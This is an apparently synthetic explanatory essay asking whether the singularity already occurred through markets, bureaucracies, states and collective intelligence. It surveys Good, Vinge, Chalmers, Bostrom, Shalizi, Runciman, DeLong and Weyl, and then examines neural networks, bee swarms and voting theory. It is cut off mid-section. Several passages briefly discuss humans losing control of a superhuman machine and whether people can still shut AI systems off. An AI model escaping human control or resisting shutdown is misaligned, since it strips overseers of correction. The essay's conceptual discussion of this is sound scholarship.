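# Whether the singularity has already happened through the collective intelligence of civilisation and its institutions

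## What would it mean for the singularity to have already happened?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical change in the growth of technology or intelligence, so large that people living before it cannot foresee life after it. In mathematics, the same word names a point where a quantity goes to infinity in finite time. Most writers place the technological singularity in the future and expect it to come from a machine superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. A smaller group thinks it has already happened. They place it when neurons formed brains, when people formed cultures, or much later, when markets, bureaucracies and corporations began to process more information than any person can follow. The statistician Cosma Shalizi places it in the long nineteenth century.

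*Superintelligence is already here, today*, from the blog Noahpinion, and Jack Clark's *Import AI 477* (2026) say the singularity has already happened because today's AI models are so capable. That is a different claim, about machines rather than brains, cultures or firms.

### Three senses of "singularity"

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion and thought the first such machine would probably be built in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention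 people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, identified the key step in the argument for an intelligence explosion. Suppose someone builds a system more intelligent than any human. For its successors to become as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, each system must be able to build one that exceeds it by a similar margin. That holds only if gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. The thesis could be false. If a 10% gain in one generation led to only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, the improvements would continue forever but total only about 21%, too little to count as an explosion.

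The argument for an intelligence explosion does not require intelligence to be a single measurable thing. Chalmers shows that it needs only a self-amplifying capacity, meaning one whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to make systems that have it. Programming skill is a plausible candidate. Other abilities, such as doing science or making weapons, then explode only to the extent that they correlate with the self-amplifying one. We can therefore look for an explosion in a society such as medieval Europe, whose intelligence we cannot measure, by asking whether its skill at training scholars and building instruments fed back into that same skill.

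The loop need not start at the human level either. Chalmers mentions that evolution might count as an indirect case, since less intelligent creatures gave rise to more intelligent ones through reproduction and selection. He then sets it aside because "creation" in the argument should mean something more direct. Anyone who dates the explosion to the first brains has to reject that restriction, because it excludes the evolution of the brain however large its effects were.

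Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, shifted the emphasis from the mechanism to what people can foresee. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) defines the singularity as the point at which existing models of the world stop working. Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and described several routes to it. Computers might wake up as superhuman intelligences, and so might large computer networks "and their associated users", so Vinge already counted a mixture of people and machines as a possible mind. Close links between people and computers might make the users superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

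Vinge's best model for the singularity is a change that has already happened to the other animals, the rise of human intelligence. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection lets them, but people can run a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected the singularity to be just as radical a change.

Vinge, though, would count an upheaval as a singularity only if it involved superhuman intellect. The mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann had earlier discussed ever-accelerating technology and some "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge remarks that von Neumann still seems to have had normal progress in mind, which on Vinge's account would bring a glut of technical riches but no singularity.

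In its loosest sense, the singularity is ordinary progress that keeps speeding up. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, sorted the discussion into three schools and named this one accelerating change. Technology helps produce more technology, so change is faster today than it was five hundred years ago, and was faster then than five thousand years ago. Yudkowsky points out that accelerating change, Vinge's limit on prediction and Good's intelligence explosion support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, a forecaster who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, must assume that the world after that arrival is predictable, which contradicts Vinge, and that progress will keep to its old timetable, which contradicts Good.

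A past event can therefore be a singularity in one sense and not in another. Farming looks like a limit on prediction, because a band of foragers could hardly have foreseen cities, tax collectors or written law. But it seems to lack Good's loop, since no forager was designing a better mind. Steam power fits accelerating change very well, but it is a weaker example of a limit on prediction: an engineer in 1850 could make a fair guess about the railways of 1860. If a singularity requires a superhuman intellect, as Vinge holds, neither farming nor steam qualifies unless the society that farms or runs the railways counts as that intellect, and much of the dispute is about whether it does.

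### Can a group be a superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A simulated brain running at ten thousand times the biological rate, for example, could read a book in a few seconds. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do work that chimpanzees cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Bostrom imagines a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. On one assumption about how rare genius is, 700,000 people of Newton's or Einstein's calibre would be alive there at once.

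The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's definition, under which the whole must vastly outperform "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Present-day companies and states are current cognitive systems, so they cannot qualify. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, agrees. It describes corporations as strong examples of collective intelligence, but says Bostrom reserves the term collective superintelligence for hypothetical systems far more powerful than today's human groups.

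The baseline in this definition changes over time, because "current" refers to whatever exists at the time. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and Bostrom allows that humanity today comes close to superintelligence by the standard of that time. So the definition sets what institutions are compared with, but it cannot by itself decide whether they are superintelligent. Comparing today's institutions with themselves automatically makes the answer "no". Comparing them with an individual person is more informative, and the answer is then not obvious.

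AISafety.info explains that groups do best on work that can be split into many human-sized pieces. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of programmers will write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates how slow a large organisation is with the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can step in about as fast as any person protecting their own gum, but any thinking that Target as a company contributes went into its procedures and incentives, perhaps months or years before.

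The same notes contain a doubt about the whole classification. Speed and quality are ways for thinking to be better, while being collective looks more like a means of making it better, as hiring more bakers is a means of baking more or better bread. If that is right, an institution's size alone doesn't show that it thinks better than a person, and one has to ask what it does faster or better.

Many arguments for a past singularity rely on emergence, which is the appearance in a whole of properties that its parts do not have separately. A person can understand a sentence, for example, though none of the tens of billions of neurons in their brain can. Collective intelligence is a narrower idea. It is the ability of a group to solve problems, as distinct from the ability of any member, so a traffic jam is emergent but not collectively intelligent. A market can be both. When frost ruins a coffee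 harvest, the price rises and café owners on another continent order less coffee, perhaps without ever hearing of the frost. Together, buyers and sellers work out how to share the shortage, though none of them set out to do so. But the parts of a market, unlike those of a brain, are themselves intelligent, so it takes some care to separate what the market adds from what the traders already knew.

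### Three claims that come apart

People who say the singularity has already happened may be making any of three claims. The historical claim is that an earlier intelligence explosion occurred. The institutional claim is that institutions are superintelligent now. The comparative claim is that either of these, if true, should change how we judge the danger from AI. Writers often conflate these claims, and the example of an imaginary island shows why they shouldn't.

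The historical claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose the islanders once learned to write, and each generation used its records to invent faster than the last. Within a century they could solve problems that had defeated all their ancestors. Then the spurt of invention ended. Today their only institution is a poorly run fishing guild, and they are building a thinking machine so unlike anything in their past that they can learn nothing about it from the earlier spurt.

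In a different history, knowledge grew at a slow, steady rate for ten thousand years, and the guild became far better than any islander at almost every kind of problem. The machine is still too strange for us to learn about it from the guild. In this case, only the institutional claim is true.

In the final case, there was no spurt and no brilliant guild, but the machine is a crowd of cooperating programs organised very much like a guild. If there had been a spurt or a brilliant guild, it would have been the best evidence available about the machine. The comparative claim is true in this case, even though there was neither, because it is about what would follow if there had been.

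The comparative claim also leaves open whether an earlier explosion that people lived through is a reassurance or a warning. In *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, AI Impacts asks whether any human organisations have the characteristics that some researchers expect to lead to catastrophe in a machine. If some do, one should ask whether to expect catastrophe from them as well. If none do, it would be useful to know what distinguishes them from the machine.

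### Four tests

Unforeseeability is a poor test for a singularity, even though it is part of what the word means, because too many changes would pass it. Hardly anyone in 1900 foresaw daily life in 2000, and that alone doesn't show that a greater intellect had arrived. Four other tests are more useful: a large gain in problem-solving, an accelerating feedback loop, agency, and loss of control by those who came before. The historical claim requires the gain and the feedback loop. The institutional claim requires the gain, and also agency if an institution is to resemble the machines people worry about. Loss of control matters most for the comparative claim.

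A gain is large if it makes many kinds of previously unsolvable problems solvable. Exceptional ability at one task is not enough, since a pocket calculator has that. The gain does not have to include wisdom. Bostrom imagines an organisation that can invent most technologies and run most businesses but still neglects the risks that destroy it. Foolish decisions by modern governments are therefore weaker evidence against collective intelligence than they may seem.

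An accelerating loop is a stricter requirement, because many large gains happen only once. Doubling the number of scientists, for example, may double the number of discoveries without leading to further gains. In the strong form of the explosion that Yudkowsky describes, each improvement must set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Two loops with the same gain per round will also look very different in the historical record if a round takes months in one and a human lifetime in the other. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes possible feedback through AI software from possible feedback through chip production, where every round may have to wait for new factories.

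Agency means having something like beliefs and goals of one's own and acting on them. A coffee price carries a great deal of information but has no goals. A company is harder to classify, since it signs contracts, pursues plans and can stick to a policy that many of its own staff dislike. A system without agency could still do enormous harm, but stopping it would not require outwitting it.

Vinge worried that humans would lose control of a superhuman machine, which he thought would no more be their tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, uses a practical test of control, which is whether people can shut AI systems off if they want to, and says they still can. No one can shut off the world economy in the same way. Governments do close stock exchanges and dissolve companies, but these are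 cases of one institution controlling another.

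## Who says it has happened, and when do they date it?

Much of the writing on a past singularity goes back to a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (Shalizi, 2010). (In physics, our past light-cone contains every event that could have affected us by now.) Shalizi wrote that the singularity has happened, that we call it the industrial revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it was over by the close of 1918. He called this a "semi-crank pet notion". His support for it was a list of six things people expect from a future singularity, each marked "Check".

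### Shalizi's six items

Shalizi starts with technology that grows exponentially, but so unpredictably that even geniuses fail to forecast it. He names no geniuses, but Thomas Malthus could serve as an example. In 1798 Malthus argued that population always tends to outrun the food supply. Over the next century Britain's population more than tripled and most of its people grew richer. This fits Vinge's idea that old models of the world stop working, if we leave aside his requirement of a superhuman intellect.

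The word "exponential" is less helpful, because something that doubles every thirty years never reaches infinity and so is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. Its percentage growth rate stays constant. The jump from very slow growth to fast growth was new. The economic historian Brad DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, dates this jump to about 1750. He writes that before 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, and a historian needed to cover some five hundred years to tell an economic story at all. Since then, economic change has been the main driver of events even within a single century.

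The transformation of ordinary life is the easiest item to accept. Most people who ever lived spent their days farming, herding, weaving, digging and building. DeLong points out that in the richest cities few people now do any of this by hand, and most people there teach, nurse, entertain or administer one another. But the Black Death was also an enormous upheaval, and it involved no growth in intelligence, so this item supports only the loosest sense of "singularity". It also fits badly with an end in 1918, because world life expectancy has more than doubled since 1800 and most of the rise came after the First World War.

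Shalizi's "annihilation" of space and time fits his dates much better. Until the 1860s, news crossed the Atlantic by ship in about ten days. After 1866, a cable carried it in minutes. Later inventions could not repeat that gain because so little delay remained; the telephone and the internet mostly let messages carry more information and cost less. The cable greatly increased what people could do together, but a one-time gain is poor evidence for a feedback loop, however abrupt it was.

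The next item, the fusion of humanity and machines, is only loosely true of the period. In *The Handover*, the Cambridge politics professor Runciman (2023) takes an example from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). A man who writes his engagements in a pocketbook has moved part of his memory out of his head, and so has become part human and part machine. This is much weaker than the fusion Vinge described, since he expected close links with computers to make their users superhuman, and a pocketbook only helps its owner keep appointments.

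### Markets, bureaucracies and what they calculate

Shalizi's case centres on the fifth item, "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing, communication and control", by which he means the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy, public or private. He calls them "the coldest of all cold monsters", Nietzsche's name for the state, and says they treat people like straw dogs, ceremonial figures that the ancient Chinese honoured and then threw away.

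In *Shoggoths amongst us*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) explains how such systems process information. On markets he follows the economist Friedrich Hayek. A battery maker needs to know only what lithium costs, not how anyone mines it, just as the café owners order less coffee without hearing of the frost. On bureaucracy he draws on the anthropologist James Scott, who describes how officials replaced detailed local knowledge with a few simple categories, which let them tax and organise people they had never met. Prices and categories both leave out most of the detail, and what remains is simple enough to act on.

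In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) draw on the historian William Cronon's account of Chicago's grain trade in the nineteenth century. Dealers sorted grain into a few broad grades, which made a national market possible because distant buyers could tell good grain from bad without inspecting it. But because the grades were crude, the owners of the grain elevators, who bought from the farmers, could mix just enough good grain into a poorer lot to lift the whole lot into a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how, since the rules looked purely technical.

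So by 1918, markets and bureaucracies did handle more information than anyone could follow. It is less clear whether the nineteenth century *created* them. Farrell and Shalizi themselves call bureaucracy an ancient social technology, and the century mainly added scale. The worst cases of people being treated as straw dogs also came later. DeLong (2025), who calls such systems "slow-AIs" in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, cites the administration of the Holocaust and the American "body count" statistics in Vietnam.

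The last item on Shalizi's list is an implacable drive by these networks to expand, and they did expand. Farrell compares the many local markets of the pre-modern world to the cells of a slime mould, which congealed into one market system, while the rules and categories of state bureaucracies spread across the world. This item is the closest to Good's loop, because a larger market can pay for more railways, and more railways make the market larger. But that loop enlarges the system's territory. An intelligence explosion needs a loop that increases the ability to make further improvements, and nothing on Shalizi's list requires one.

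Shalizi chose the word "drive" with some reluctance, because "purpose" and "agenda" seemed to him too human for these networks. He says they "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", although they calculate without pause. People who cite the post as saying that markets are superintelligent have missed this. Shalizi rejects the institutional claim, or at least declines to make it. He doesn't quite make the historical claim either, since he describes an explosion of technology and organisation, not of intelligence. His six ticks describe an upheaval that outran everyone's forecasts and left behind a strange new kind of system, which is a substantial observation but not a singularity by Vinge's definition.

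### Did it end in 1918?

Shalizi gives no reason for choosing 1918, and the writers who followed him have mostly dropped it. In a note on reposting his 2013 essay, DeLong calls 1776 to 1914 the real singularity in human history. The essay describes two stages. The British Industrial Revolution, dated 1750 to 1870, opened up the possibilities, and the twentieth century, dated 1870 to 2010, set the patterns that the rest of the world is likely to grow into. In 2013 only 5% of people lived in countries with an income per head above $40,000 a year, and only 10% in countries above $20,000. DeLong expected everyone else to take much of the twenty-first and twenty-second centuries to reach those incomes.

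These dates are easier to reconcile if we separate invention from spread. The joint-stock company, the telegraph, the census and the world grain market all existed by 1918, so an early end date is defensible if the singularity was the arrival of such things. If it was a change in how most people live, it has to last three centuries or more, and it is then hard to see what the word "singularity" adds to "industrialisation".

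The political scientists Musgrave and Nexon (2013), in *Singularity or Aberration?*, question whether the nineteenth century was a permanent break. They suggest it may instead have been an interruption, in which Western Europe and its offshoots temporarily displaced the older centres of wealth and power. That could be true of international politics. It seems less plausible for the economy, since the new way of life has outlasted European dominance, and DeLong now finds it as fully developed in the cities of East Asia as in those of the North Atlantic.

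Shalizi himself moved the end date without remarking on it. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay for *The Economist*, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) wrote that the true singularity *began* at least two centuries ago, with the industrial revolution. In H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, a shoggoth is a shapeless monster, a servant that rebelled against its makers. It had become an internet joke about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which the joke depicts as something alien behind a friendly mask. Farrell and Shalizi accepted the comparison and added that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries: the market system, bureaucracy and even electoral democracy. In their view, a language model resembles these institutions because it also condenses a mass of human knowledge, in its case text, into something usable.

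*On Shoggothim* (2023), on Shalizi's blog Three-Toed Sloth, adds that the older monsters not only consume what human minds produce but also run on human beings, as a program runs on a computer. Seth, a commenter on Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, objected that because of this dependence every market and ministry would vanish if humanity did, whereas people who fear AI fear something that could carry on without us. The post itself approves of the comparison but questions limiting it to the past two centuries. Another commenter, Paul Clapham, proposed religions as older shoggoths.

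*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the academic version of the argument, without the comparison to monsters. It places large AI models at the end of two histories. One is of cultural technologies, which let people use what others have learned: language, then pictures, writing, print, film and video. The other is of social technologies, which coordinate people's decisions, chiefly markets, democracies and bureaucracies. All of them work with summaries that lose information, sometimes disastrously. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key figures for the whole economy and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building up.

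Farrell and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to think of large models mainly as intelligent agents. That conclusion fits a chatbot answering from its training text better than an AI system working alone on a long task, but their history doesn't depend on it. The history depends instead on people's ability to perceive the world, revise their beliefs and invent new goals, because without those individual abilities the technologies would have nothing to pass on. This reliance on individuals counts against the idea that any institution is superintelligent.

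By 2026, Farrell and Shalizi no longer gave an end date. *AI as Social Technology* still says that the singularity began two centuries ago, but it now treats AI as another stage in what they call the Long Industrial Revolution. This is probably the more defensible view of the history, but it weakens the original idea, because we can't already have come through an event that is still going on.

### States and corporations as artificial agents

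Runciman's version starts earlier. His "First Singularity" is the transformation of human life that modern states and corporations helped to bring about. He dates the modern state from the seventeenth century and the modern corporation from the eighteenth and nineteenth, but most of the changes he describes, such as rapid economic growth and enormous cities, happened in the past two hundred years. He lists capitalism, the scientific revolution and luck among the rival explanations, and says only that states and corporations "facilitated" the transformation. He suggests that AI may bring a second such transformation. He had already compared states, corporations and AI in a 2017 talk, *States, corporations, thinking machines*, and the writers Charles Stross, Ted Chiang and Tim Maly have made a similar comparison for corporations alone.

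People compared the state to a machine long before the computer. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described the heart as a spring, the nerves as strings and the joints as wheels. He reasoned that if a watch can have a kind of artificial life, people can also make an artificial man. He thought they had already made one in the state, which was "of greater stature and strength than the Naturall".

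Hobbes mentions stature and strength there, but not intelligence. The historian George Dyson reads *Leviathan* as describing a kind of diffuse artificial brain, which would make Hobbes a forerunner of today's neural networks. Runciman finds the idea attractive but wrong. Hobbes never calls the state a thinking machine, and he doesn't think a watch can think either. He had just seen the Thirty Years War and was living through the upheaval of the English Civil War. He believed that groups are usually stupider than the people in them, and he wanted a state that would keep working even with a fool in charge.

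Runciman therefore argues that the state has superagency but not superintelligence. Its decisions are recognisably human, but their consequences go far beyond what a person could bring about. He illustrates the difference with a management-course exercise in which team members cross an imaginary river by helping each other from one paper island to the next. The team needs a collective body to act as the bridge and a collective mind to agree on a plan. In other settings, different people supply the body and the mind. Migrant labourers supplied the strength to build the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar, while others made the decisions.

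Runciman's position is clearer than Shalizi's and partly conflicts with it. Both deny that the new systems are intelligent in the way people are. But Shalizi declines to attribute purposes to them, while Runciman thinks the ability to act in their own right defines states and corporations. A market, which is half of Shalizi's case, doesn't sign anything or make decisions, so it would not be an agent in Runciman's sense.

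Runciman also has to explain why ancient Rome doesn't count, since the Roman state was powerful and lasted longer than any state that exists today. He answers that people can copy modern states and corporations almost anywhere, whereas pre-modern institutions were very hard to transplant. Denmark and South Korea, he argues, must owe their prosperity partly to a shared blueprint, because they have little else in common. I am not sure the difference between modern and pre-modern institutions is as sharp as he needs it to be. Benedictine monks founded monasteries across Europe on a single written rule, more than a thousand years before the modern corporation. Copying became much faster and more common in the modern period, which may be enough for a turning point, but the seventeenth century then seems a rather arbitrary date for it.

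### Thousands of years of superintelligence

DeLong and the economist Glen Weyl make the claim that Shalizi and Runciman avoid, and both look much further back in history. When DeLong introduced Shalizi's talk *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026) to his readers, he dated "The Real ASI" to about 3000 BC. He uses ASI, which usually stands for artificial superintelligence, to mean "Anthology Super-Intelligence", the collective human mind. He says writing and calculation joined people across time and space into a single intelligence.

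Shalizi is more cautious in the talk itself. He takes from the historian Jacques Barzun a distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with that person, and intellect, the common stock of habits, symbols and methods that intelligent people leave behind. Inventing the alphabet took many separate acts of intelligence, and a child can now use it without repeating any of them. On this view, the stock of knowledge built up since 3000 BC could be immense without being intelligent, just as a library can. DeLong's name for it presupposes that a big enough store of intellect, with people drawing on it, amounts to a mind.

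DeLong has also proposed earlier beginnings. In *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?* (2025), he asks whether the smartphone is just the latest step in a history of collective thinking that goes back millions of years. In *Anthology Super-Intelligence* (2026), he says that humans cooperated first and that their intelligence emerged from that cooperation.

His evidence there is a television programme, *Naked and Afraid*, which leaves two people in a wilderness with one tool each. Melissa Miller, a survival expert, lost 17 pounds in 21 days in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Her partner, a former US Army Ranger, lost 32. Their experience illustrates how little a skilled person can do alone, even with a crew and medics standing by. But the two had lost their companions, equipment and local knowledge together, so we can't tell which loss mattered most. The example also doesn't help with the date,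 since the same result would be expected whether cooperation made our ancestors intelligent or merely kept them fed.

Weyl, who works at Microsoft Research, made his case in two lectures in late 2025. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said superintelligence has been here for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because these have capabilities that individuals lack. Columbia University's announcement of *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* (2025) adds markets to the list.

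Besides a list, Weyl offers a mechanism, common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, each onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody can act on it until a child laughs and they all learn what the others have seen. A group can therefore become more or less capable without any member learning a new fact about the world. The Columbia Data Science Institute's account of his second lecture gives the example of China's "50 Cent Army", which floods social media with distractions so that people who privately agree never find out that they do.

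He also cites Kaizen, a Japanese method of factory management adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave workers selected information about the wider production process, and the workers then found better ways to do their own step. This is a small case of an organisation improving itself, though it dates back decades rather than thousands of years.

The weakness of Weyl's case is its low bar for superintelligence. If a group only has to do what no member could do alone, four people carrying a piano qualify. His stricter test, reported in the same Gazette article, is that an intelligent system monitors its own functioning and responds to new information by an internal logic. Many companies would pass, and so might a human body keeping its temperature steady. Both tests are much weaker than the meaning of superintelligence used so far. Weyl may partly agree, since the abstract on Harvard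 Law School's page for the lecture invites people, together with their environment and machines, to "become a collectively self-aware global superintelligence", which suggests that they aren't one yet.

### Do so many dates weaken the idea?

The candidates now run from the first brains, which would fall under the indirect case that Chalmers set aside, to the First World War.

| Event and rough date | Who points to it | What changed | Do they call the result intelligent? |
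|---|---|---|---|
| Brains, over 500 million years ago | Chalmers, as an indirect case | Evolution produced more intelligent creatures | Yes |
| Cooperation and language, up to millions of years ago | DeLong | People pooled what they learned | Yes |
| Writing, about 3000 BC | DeLong, introducing Shalizi | Knowledge outlived the people who had it | Yes |
| Religions and cultures, thousands of years ago | Weyl | Groups gained abilities that no member had | Yes |
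| Modern states and corporations, from the seventeenth century | Runciman | Artificial agents acted on a superhuman scale | No |
| Industry, from the late eighteenth century | Shalizi | Markets and bureaucracies grew beyond anyone's grasp | No |

The last column explains much of the disagreement. Those who date the event to thousands of years ago or earlier are talking about intelligence, while those who date it to the modern period are talking about power, growth and organisation. DeLong appears in both groups because his 2013 essay is about work and income and his later pieces are about knowledge.

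A sceptic could fairly argue that the disagreement over dates refutes the idea. If five historians dated a battle to five different centuries, we would doubt that they meant the same battle. If language, writing, the chartered company and the steam engine all count as the singularity, there is no obvious reason to leave out farming or the printing press. Each of these writers started with a change they already thought important and then called it the singularity, rather than starting with a measure of intelligence and looking for when it jumped.

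The reply is that there may have been several singularities, and that this wouldn't cast doubt on whether any happened. Runciman says the singularity "is not singular". DeLong, in *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, describes a succession of ages, from the classical and medieval through mass production to the age of the algorithm. James Evans, who co-wrote the *Science* article, sets out a sequence of earlier intelligence explosions with Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas. The later steps seem to depend on the earlier ones. Writing required language, and a railway company needs written contracts and a state to enforce them.

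This reply works, but it replaces the claim that *the* singularity has happened with the claim that several large changes have. For these changes to form a series, the same thing has to have grown each time, and at present the writers are measuring different things: income, stored knowledge, the power to act and the ability to coordinate. The gaps between the dates shrink from hundreds of millions of years to a century or two, but this doesn't show that a single process is accelerating. People who list great events from memory will always include more recent events than ancient ones, so the gaps would shrink even if nothing had accelerated.

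## How does intelligence arise from parts that lack it?

All the proposed dates, from the first brains to the industrial economy, make sense only if a collection of parts can solve problems that none of its parts can solve alone. Almost nobody doubts that brains do this. Whether a swarm of insects, a company or a market does something similar depends on how its parts interact.

### Neurons

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other neurons through connections of different strengths. Some connections make it more likely to fire and others make it less likely. In the simplest model, the neuron multiplies each signal by the strength, or weight, of its connection, adds up the results and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Real neurons are more complicated, but this model is enough to show how a whole can do more than its parts.

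Suppose a single unit of this kind has to fire when exactly one of two lights is on. Its threshold must be above zero, or it would fire with both lights off. It must also fire for either light alone, so the weight of each light's connection must be at least the threshold. When both lights are on, the total is then at least twice the threshold, so the unit fires when it shouldn't, whatever the weights are.

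Three simple units can together detect when exactly one of two lights is on. An "either" unit fires when at least one light is on, and a "both" unit fires only when both are. The "either" unit excites an output unit and the "both" unit inhibits it equally strongly, so the output unit fires only when exactly one light is on. No unit can do this alone, and the ability comes entirely from how they are connected.

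A network learns by changing its weights. When it gives a wrong answer, each weight can shift slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many examples the network may do the task well, although nobody worked out the weights in advance. Brains probably use different rules, which scientists only partly understand, but they also learn largely by strengthening and weakening connections. A brain's knowledge lies in the whole pattern of connections, and a single neuron holds very little of it.

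### How a swarm chooses a home

People can watch the parts at work in a honeybee swarm. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and Passino, 2006) describes how a swarm finds a new nest. In late spring or early summer, the queen and about half the workers of a strong colony leave the hive and cluster on a nearby branch. They need a hollow of more than 20 litres with a small entrance, several metres above the ground. A few hundred scouts search for one while the rest of the swarm, which may number 10,000 bees, hangs still and saves energy.

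A scout that finds a possible site flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. The angle of the dance shows the direction of the site, and the length of each waggle run shows the distance. She dances more circuits for a better site. After her first visit, she may dance 100 or more for an excellent site but only about a dozen for a mediocre one. Other scouts follow the dance, fly to the site and inspect it themselves, and they dance for it only if they also find it good.

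Scouts keep returning to their site, and they dance about 15 fewer circuits after each trip until they stop. This magnifies differences in quality between sites. A bee that starts with 90 circuits dances 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in total, while a bee that starts with 30 dances only 30 + 15 = 45, so a threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference overall. More dancing also recruits more scouts, who then dance themselves. Because the number of uncommitted scouts is limited, the best site draws recruits away from the others. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* (2018) presents a later mathematical model of the swarm that also includes stop signals, which scouts for one site give to bees dancing for another. A bee that receives several of these signals becomes uncommitted again.

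The swarm chooses a nest site when about 10 to 20 scout bees are there at the same time. The scouts then fly back to the cluster and press against the other bees while vibrating their wing muscles, which prompts the swarm to warm up for flight. It usually takes off an hour or more later.

Seeley and colleagues tested this quorum rule on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, where there are few trees and so no natural nest sites to distract the bees. When they put five good nest boxes side by side, the scouts spread out among them and took longer to reach a quorum in any one box. The swarms took 442 minutes on average to leave, compared with 196 when there was only one box. In another experiment, swarms could choose between four boxes of 15 litres and one of 40. The scouts never found the large box first, but the swarm chose it in four trials out of five.

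The swarm compares the boxes through the rising and falling numbers of scouts, so no single bee has to compare them. Most of the swarm never visits any site, and most scouts visit only one, as *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* points out. Ants may manage with an even simpler rule. In the model of *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (2011), a colony can choose well if each ant that visits a possible nest either commits to it or keeps searching, and is more likely to commit if the nest is good.

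Neurons in a brain circuit and animals in a group interact in similar patterns, according to *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* (2013). A bee's stop signal, for example, does much the same job as the check from the "both" unit. But a bee is far more capable than a neuron. It can navigate, judge the size of a hole and remember where it has been, though it lacks a view of all the options.

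The details of the rules matter a great deal. Seeley and colleagues simulated swarms with altered behaviour and found that a smaller quorum led to faster but often worse decisions. If the dances faded too slowly, several sites reached a quorum at once and the swarm failed to decide. Most ways of connecting thousands of bees would probably produce nothing intelligent, and natural selection had millions of years to find one that does, far longer than human institutions have had.

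### Five mechanisms in human groups

#### Pooling judgements

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority vote gives the right answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each of *n* voters, an odd number, is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

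The formula adds up the chances of every result in which more than half the voters are right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right about 65% of the time, among eleven about 75%, and among 101 about 98%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, larger groups do worse, and a majority vote among 101 is right about 2% of the time.

The gain comes from errors cancelling out, so it disappears when people make the same errors. Suppose 41 of the 101 voters form a bloc that copies one person's answer, while the other 60 judge for themselves. Every voter is still right 60% of the time. But whenever the bloc is wrong, at least 51 of the other 60 must be right to outvote it, which almost never happens. The majority is therefore right about 60% of the time, no better than one person. Even a bloc of 21 reduces the majority's accuracy to about 71%.

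People can share errors without copying one another. If the available evidence is misleading on a quarter of questions, each voter might be right 30% of the time on those and 70% on the rest, which still averages 60%. A large group will then be wrong on nearly all of the first kind and right on nearly all of the second, so its accuracy will be about 75%, and adding another million voters won't improve it. Economists who all learned from the same textbooks may be in this position.

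The way a group combines opinions also affects how badly stubborn members or corrupted messages harm its decisions. In the models in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2026), groups that use something like the bees' stop signals cope remarkably well with either problem.

#### Correcting each other

Discussion makes people's judgements less independent, but it also lets them find each other's mistakes. AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment by Shaw in which groups of four worked on reasoning problems. On two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer usually rejected them.

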